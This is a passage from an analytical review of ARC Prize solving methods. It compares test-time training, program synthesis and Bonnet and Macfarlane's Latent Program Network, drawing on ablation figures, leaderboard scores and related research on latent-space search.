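Cole and Osman published their own account, *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, in June 2025. They describe a procedure called AIRV ("augment, inference, reverse-augmentation and vote"), which follows the same basic sequence as the transformed predictions and voting described above. By their figures, AIRV multiplied their private-set score by 2.6, and test-time fine-tuning multiplied it by a further 3. Their account appeared seven months after the prize paper, so it can't establish who thought of each detail first.

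By this report's test, TTT on ARC was not a new concept in November 2024. The leave-one-out format has a better claim to being new, although it also had a precedent, which Akyürek et al. cite. MetaICL (2022), by Sewon Min and colleagues, trained models on prompts made of solved examples, but did so before test time and on other tasks. Moving that format to test time and building it from the puzzle's own pairs is a modest idea, and the BIG-Bench Hard results support it well. MindsAI may have been privately doing the same thing. The paper's most secure contribution is empirical, since it measured the parts of a method that the leading team had kept largely to itself and published the results.

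### Can better training replace programs?

Li and colleagues said that their main finding contradicted Cole's team, which favoured transduction with TTT. Akyürek and colleagues disagreed with Li's team, pointing to the overlap figures cited earlier. With their TTT, the neural model solved 73.5% of the puzzles that the program writer solved, up from 42.2%.

Any improvement would produce some of that increase. If the two models' successes were unrelated, a model that solves 53% of all puzzles would also solve about 53% of the puzzles the program writer solved. The 73.5% is well above that, so the two models solved many of the same puzzles, perhaps only because some puzzles are easier for any model.

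It is also unclear which BARC model the 42.2% describes. The published scores imply an overlap of at most 46% of the program writer's puzzles in the small controlled study and at most 64% in the scaled-up system. If the 42.2% comes from the small study, part of the rise is due to BARC's larger training set rather than better TTT.

Li and colleagues replied that without their models, including the program writer, the other team's score falls from 61.9% to 47.1%. They concluded that sophisticated TTT "does not fully substitute for program synthesis". But the 47.1% system lacks two things, the program writer and the neural model trained on BARC's data. The scores for all four combinations, each using the new TTT method, separate the two:

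| Neural model | Alone | With BARC's program writer |
|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues' own | 47.1% | 58.5% |
| BARC's | 53.0% | 61.9% |

Adding the program writer gains 11.4 points with the weaker neural model and 8.9 with the stronger one, so programs still helped after the best available TTT. That supports the conclusion in the reply, though the fair comparison is with the stronger model's 53.0%, not the weaker model's 47.1%. The gain also fits the overlap between the two methods. The program writer solved 38% of the public puzzles, and the neural model solved 73.5% of those. The remaining 26.5% come to about 10 points.

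The neural model alone did nearly as well as BARC's whole original ensemble, which scored 54.4%, so a score in the fifties did not require written programs at test time. But the neural models had learned from puzzles that programs generated, so their training still depended a good deal on symbolic code.

The text gives the joint score as 61.9%, but the 2025 table and the organisers' leaderboard give 62.8%, a difference of about four puzzles. Both figures are slightly above the average person's score. The 15-point drop to 47.5% on the semi-private set is a more serious concern, because Chollet and colleagues treat a score as overfit if the results on the two sets differ by more than 10 points. Akyürek et al. suggest that the semi-private puzzles may differ in kind. They also concede that Llama might have seen the public puzzles during its original training.

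Programs have continued to improve the scores of neural systems. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a solver with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest with 24.03%, the solver reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. The size of the gain is approximate because the leaderboard and the final results use different puzzles.

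### Test-time training since 2024

TTT became standard among the leading contest entries. *ARC Prize 2025* credits it with the top scores of both 2024 and 2025. NVARC built on the ARChitects' 2024 system, which used TTT, and added a lot of synthetic training data. MindsAI came third in 2025 with 12.64%, using TTT, voting and other refinements. In the third-prize paper that year, Isaac Liao and Albert Gu relied on TTT alone. Their network has only 76,000 parameters, starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

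In the 2026 contest, four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and the best reached 91.25%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, attributes the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation". Test-time adaptation is a broader term than TTT and can leave the model's weights unchanged.

The 2024 ablations left open whether transformations help by adding variety or simply by adding training. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) partly answer this in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* by varying the two separately. They used two small networks: VARC, which treats the grids as images, and TRM, which refines its answer in repeated loops. For a typical puzzle, each network trained on either 51 or 1,001 transformed versions, with either about 15,000 or about 300,000 training examples in total.

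More training helped in every comparison, with a median gain of about 6 points for VARC and 5 for TRM. More variety helped TRM in nine comparisons out of ten but VARC in only three. With the larger amount of training, VARC took 191 to 198 GPU-hours to get through the 400 puzzles, instead of 12 to 18. Neither network is a language model, and each result comes from a single run, so the small differences mean little. Still, more training helped so consistently that the 16-puzzle loss in the 2024 ablation is weak evidence that variety itself helps.

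Two 2025 papers offer some theory on why TTT works. *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* proves that it helps in one-layer linear transformers, a drastically simplified relative of the networks in language models, even with a single weight update. *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* studies the harder case where the relation between inputs and outputs is nonlinear. These results make it less surprising that a few updates on a few examples can help, but they are far from explaining why an 8-billion-parameter model learns one ARC rule from three pairs and fails to learn another.

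## Bonnet and Macfarlane: searching a space of learned programs

*Searching Latent Program Spaces* (Macfarlane and Bonnet, 2024) describes a system that adapts to each puzzle by adjusting 256 numbers while keeping its neural network's weights fixed, unlike test-time training, which adjusts the weights. (The final version of the paper lists the authors in this order, and the prize announcement lists Bonnet first.) The numbers form a latent program, a vector that represents the puzzle's rule and guides the network as it turns an input grid into an output grid. People can't read the rule from the vector, but the system can search for a good vector and test it on the demonstration pairs. The method therefore has features of both induction and transduction.

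### How the network finds a rule

The Latent Program Network (LPN) consists of an encoder and a decoder. Both are small transformers, the type of network behind language models, but they train from scratch on grids. To solve a puzzle, the system takes four steps:

1. The encoder turns each demonstration pair, separately, into a vector.
2. The system averages the vectors to get a first guess at the rule.
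3. It checks how well the decoder reproduces the known outputs with that vector, and repeatedly adjusts the vector to improve the fit.
4. The decoder applies the best vector found to the test input.

Suppose the vectors for the row puzzle had only two numbers, with reversal at (1, 0) and sorting at (0, 1). (In the real network, the individual numbers have no obvious meaning.) The pairs [1,0,0] → [0,0,1] and [7,7,0] → [0,7,7] fit both rules, so the encoder might put both at (0.4, 0.6). Only reversal fits [2,0,3] → [3,0,2], so that pair goes to (1, 0). The average of the three is (0.6, 0.4), an uncertain mixture of the two rules.

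The search then looks for the vector z that maximises this total:

L(z) = log p(y₁ | x₁, z) + … + log p(yₖ | xₖ, z)

Here x₁ and y₁ are the input and output grids of the first demonstration pair, k is the number of pairs, and p(y₁ | x₁, z) is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct output, given the input and the vector. Each logarithm is zero if the decoder is certain of the correct output, and negative otherwise. At (0.6, 0.4), the decoder might give the correct output a probability of 0.9 for the two ambiguous pairs but only 0.5 for [2,0,3], so the total is −0.90.

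Because the decoder is a smooth function of z, calculus gives the direction in which the total rises fastest. The search moves the vector a little way in that direction, then repeats:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + α∇L(zₜ)

In this rule, zₜ is the vector after t steps, starting from the average z₀, and α is the step size. The gradient ∇L(zₜ) lists how fast the total rises as each number in the vector increases. If the gradient were (2, −2) and α were 0.1, the first step would take the vector from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.2), closer to the reversal vector. After a few more steps, every correct output might have a probability of 0.95, for a total of −0.15. Given [0,4,5], the decoder would then output [5,4,0], while the sorting vector would have produced [0,4,5].

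The three prize papers thus change very different things when a new puzzle arrives:

| Approach | What changes for each puzzle | Role of the demonstration pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Program synthesis | The text of a program | Any program that gets a pair wrong fails |
| Test-time training | The network's weights | They become training examples |
| LPN | A vector of 256 numbers | They show which way to move the vector |

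### Why the training includes a search

During training, the network receives several pairs that follow the same rule and has to reproduce each output from the average of the other pairs' vectors. If it could use the pair's own vector, the encoder could store a picture of the output there and the decoder could copy it, without either learning a rule. A stored picture of [0,0,1] doesn't help the decoder produce [3,0,2] when the hidden pair is [2,0,3] → [3,0,2]. Akyürek and colleagues hide pairs in a similar way, but on the puzzle being solved, when LPN's encoder and decoder have already finished training.

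One pair usually fits many rules, so the encoder outputs a normal distribution over vectors, and the system draws one vector from it. A second term in the loss penalises distributions that differ greatly from a standard normal, which keeps the space of programs compact.

Nothing described so far makes that space easy to search. The decoder could give sensible outputs for the vectors the encoder usually produces and erratic ones everywhere else. So Macfarlane and Bonnet also run a few search steps during training, before computing the loss, so that the network learns to produce vectors that work well after a search has refined them. These steps take a lot of compute. The authors used at most five, and only one on ARC, in a short final phase of training.

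### The Pattern task

Macfarlane and Bonnet first tested this on an artificial problem, the Pattern task. Each input is a black 10-by-10 grid with one blue cell, and the output has a 4-by-4 pattern pasted at that cell. The pattern stays the same within a puzzle and differs between puzzles. The networks had about 1 million parameters, and the scores are averages over three training runs:

| Test patterns | Search steps in training | No search at test time | 100 search steps at test time |
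|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 | 3.2% | 67.5% |
| Familiar | 1 | 8.6% | 99.5% |
| Unfamiliar | 0 | 0.3% | 41.1% |
| Unfamiliar | 1 | 0.0% | 88.0% |

The familiar and unfamiliar rows come from separate experiments. Without search in training, results varied widely from run to run, with standard deviations of 20 and 30 points. A single search step in training raised the scores and made them more consistent. The gradient was essential. The network that scored 99.5% by following it scored only 10.2% when the system tried 250 random vectors instead.

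This is good evidence that the mechanism works on a very simple kind of rule. The "program" here is a picture of 16 cells, so finding it means recovering the picture. The unfamiliar patterns differed from the familiar ones only in being denser. Half the cells of each pattern were black in training, and none were in the hardest test. Two ARC puzzles usually differ much more.

### Large gains and low scores on ARC

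The 2024 version of LPN had 39 million parameters. Bonnet and Macfarlane trained it only on RE-ARC's examples of the 400 training puzzles so that nothing from the evaluation puzzles could leak into its training data. This is harder to guarantee when a commercial language model writes the training puzzles, as in Li and colleagues' system. With 200 search steps, LPN's score on the public evaluation set rose from 3.25% to 9.88%. It scored 3% on the private set.

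The gap between 9.88% and 3% is about three standard errors, so it probably isn't due to chance. Overfitting can't explain much of it either, because the network had never trained on the public evaluation puzzles, and Bonnet and Macfarlane used its scores on those puzzles only to choose how long to search. So the private puzzles were probably harder, at least for this network.

The search can find only rules that the decoder can carry out, and this decoder could carry out a limited range of them. Even on the 400 training puzzles, whose rules it had been trained on, LPN solved only 24.83% without search and 46.13% with 300 search steps. Bonnet and Macfarlane ran out of computing power and ended training after five days, while the network was still improving. They expected a longer run to do better.

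The final version has 178 million parameters. Its score on the public evaluation set rises from 7.75% with the smallest computing budget for the search to 15.50% with the largest. The first hundredfold increase in the budget raises the score to 15.25%, and another hundredfold increase lets the model solve one more puzzle.

One of the paper's three listed contributions is that search during training yields "significant performance improvements". This is true on the Pattern task but barely true on ARC, where the network scored 15.50% with a search step in training and 15.10% without. The difference is less than two puzzles out of 400, and the authors call it marginal.

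### Does fine-tuning overfit?

Macfarlane and Bonnet object to fine-tuning at test time (TTT) because it takes a lot of compute and can overfit when there is little data. It overfitted badly in one of their experiments, which used rules that transform sequences of numbers. TTT's accuracy fell from 78% to 73% after ten steps and to 12% after a hundred, while LPN's rose from 71% to 86% and then slipped to 82%. How far TTT's accuracy falls depends on the step size, however, and they used one ten times smaller when they tuned TTT for the unfamiliar patterns.

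There was no such collapse on ARC. TTT trailed LPN at low computing budgets but matched it at high ones. This supports the claim that latent search is more efficient, but not that it is more accurate at high budgets. Together the two methods solved 22% of the puzzles, split about evenly between those solved only by LPN, only by TTT and by both.

For this comparison, Bonnet and Macfarlane applied TTT to a small network of their own with a similar design. This is a sensible control, because LPN might otherwise have lost simply because the language model was bigger. But as they describe it, their TTT trains only on the original demonstration pairs, without the transformed copies. Akyürek and colleagues solved far fewer puzzles when they removed those copies. LPN matched a basic form of TTT, and a stronger form might well have beaten it.

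### What was new about searching a latent space

This is the most openly conceptual of the three prize papers. It proposes a new architecture, uses no pretrained language model and adds no synthetic puzzles except new examples of the training rules. In the organisers' report, Chollet and colleagues call the method a variant of TTT that searches "in the latent space of an LLM" (a large language model), but LPN contains no language model and keeps its weights fixed at test time. They add, more accurately, that it is neither fine-tuning nor discrete search.

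Macfarlane and Bonnet acknowledge that the underlying idea was older. The closest precursor they cite is LEO (latent embedding optimization), which Rusu, Rao and colleagues built to classify images from a few labelled examples (*Meta-Learning with Latent Embedding Optimization*, 2018). LEO encodes the examples as a vector and follows the gradient to a vector that fits them better. It then trains the whole system on how well the result handles held-out examples. LPN's training procedure is very nearly the same, including the term that keeps the distribution of vectors close to a bell curve.

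The main difference is in the decoder. LEO's decoder generates weights for a separate classifier, while LPN's produces the output grid directly from the vector and an input grid. LPN can also skip a compute-heavy part of LEO's training, which tracks how each change to the network would alter the search. On the familiar patterns, skipping it raised LPN's score from 94.1% to 99.5%. These changes simplify LEO, but Rusu and colleagues had already noted that their approach could work for any model that maps observations to outputs.

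Earlier methods also anticipated other parts of LPN's design. LEAPS (2021) learned a latent space of programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up markers. It needed the text of the programs, written in a human-designed language, whereas LPN needs only inputs and outputs. COMPASS (2023), which Bonnet co-wrote, searched a latent space to solve problems like planning a travelling salesman's route. In semi-amortised variational inference (2018), a statistical technique, a network makes a quick estimate for each new case, and gradient steps then refine it. Bonnet and Macfarlane describe LPN's search as an instance of this technique. LPN's averaging of the pairs' vectors also resembles a step in Neural Processes, another 2018 method.

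LPN seems to be new in combining a space of rules learned from examples alone with a decoder that executes those rules and can therefore also supply the gradient for the search. This is a conceptual contribution, though a smaller one than the phrase "new architecture" suggests.

*Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis, 2024) tested whether a latent space is a good place to search by comparing LEAPS and similar systems with a simple search over program text. The text search starts with a random Karel program, tries 250 small random changes to it, moves to a better version if there is one, and repeats until there isn't. It matched or beat latent search on all ten tasks. In one task, the program has to find a marker that opens a second room and then reach a goal there. The text search scored 0.84 on average, while every latent method stopped at 0.50, the reward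 for finding the marker. The latent space did contain good programs for this task, but the searches got stuck before reaching them.

This doesn't refute LPN, because the Karel searches had no gradient to follow and could evaluate a vector only by decoding it into a program and running it. LPN's failure with random vectors on the Pattern task fits the same explanation. But Carvalho and colleagues argue that work on latent search should include a direct search of program text as a baseline, and there is no such controlled comparison for LPN on ARC. Li and colleagues' program-writing system scored much higher on the same public puzzles, but it used a far larger, pretrained model and more varied training data.

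### How far a single vector goes

The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) treats methods that optimise a model's internal states at test time, usually with fixed weights, as a separate family. *Latent Heuristic Search* (2026) applies the idea to problem-solving shortcuts for tasks such as the travelling salesman problem. It searches over vectors that it can turn back into runnable code, guided by the gradient of a separate network that predicts the code's quality. Far from the training examples, the search can make "false ascents", in which the predicted improvement doesn't appear when the code runs.

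On ARC, adjusting only a vector has not scaled well so far. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) tried this with TRM, the small looping network from the previous section, and compared the approach with Bonnet and Macfarlane's. TRM has a separate vector for each puzzle, and tuning only these vectors scored near zero on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Fine-tuning the whole network worked much better, and McGovern's best competition entry used this method to score 6.67% on the semi-private set.

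Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, provide a closer test. They used VARC, the network that treats grids as images, which also has a vector for each puzzle but no encoder to suggest a starting point. Within two attempts, it solved these shares of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set:

| What changes at test time | Puzzles solved |
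|---|---|
| Only the vector | 17.2% |
| Vector and network together | 53.8% |
| Vector first, then network | 55.2% |

VARC had trained on the ARC training puzzles and RE-ARC examples, much as LPN had, and its vector-only score is close to LPN's 15.50%. The designs differ, so the match may be a coincidence. But updating the network's weights tripled VARC's score, which makes it more likely that TTT merely matched LPN because Macfarlane and Bonnet had used a weak form of it. Searching more, by trying several starting vectors and applying two vectors in sequence, raised VARC's vector-only score slightly, to 20.3%.

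The vectors do capture something about the rules. Deliège and colleagues made a set of 121 puzzles in which a single cell moves up to five places horizontally and up to five vertically. After training on some of these moves, the system could usually find a vector for a new move that lay between familiar ones, but not for a move beyond them. The researchers also found no way to combine "three to the right" and "one to the right" into "four to the right". They suspect that no vector would make the network carry out such combinations, because it was never trained on them.

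The 2024 version of the LPN paper had already warned that a continuous vector might not represent complex programs well. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vector with a sequence of symbols from a vocabulary that the network learns during training. The decoder executes the symbols one at a time, so a longer program can do more. During the search, each position holds a weighted mixture of symbols rather than a single symbol, which gives the search a gradient to follow.

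They trained the new model to shift sequences of numbers by one to five places and tested it on shifts of six to ten. It scored 99%, against 3% for LPN with search. The new model had developed its own symbols for shifts of one and two places, and it built a shift of eight from four of the first and two of the second. When the models were trained only on single operations and tested on chains of them, the new model scored 91% and LPN 29%. Without search, the new model scored 0% on the longer shifts and 17% on the chained operations.

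On DeepCoder, a benchmark of short programs that process lists of numbers, the new model did better than LPN on longer programs and new combinations, but LPN did better when familiar concepts came in a different order or the task added new operations. Macfarlane and colleagues did not test the new model on ARC. Its programs cannot branch, so the model could not yet express a rule like "reverse the row if it contains a 7, otherwise sort it".
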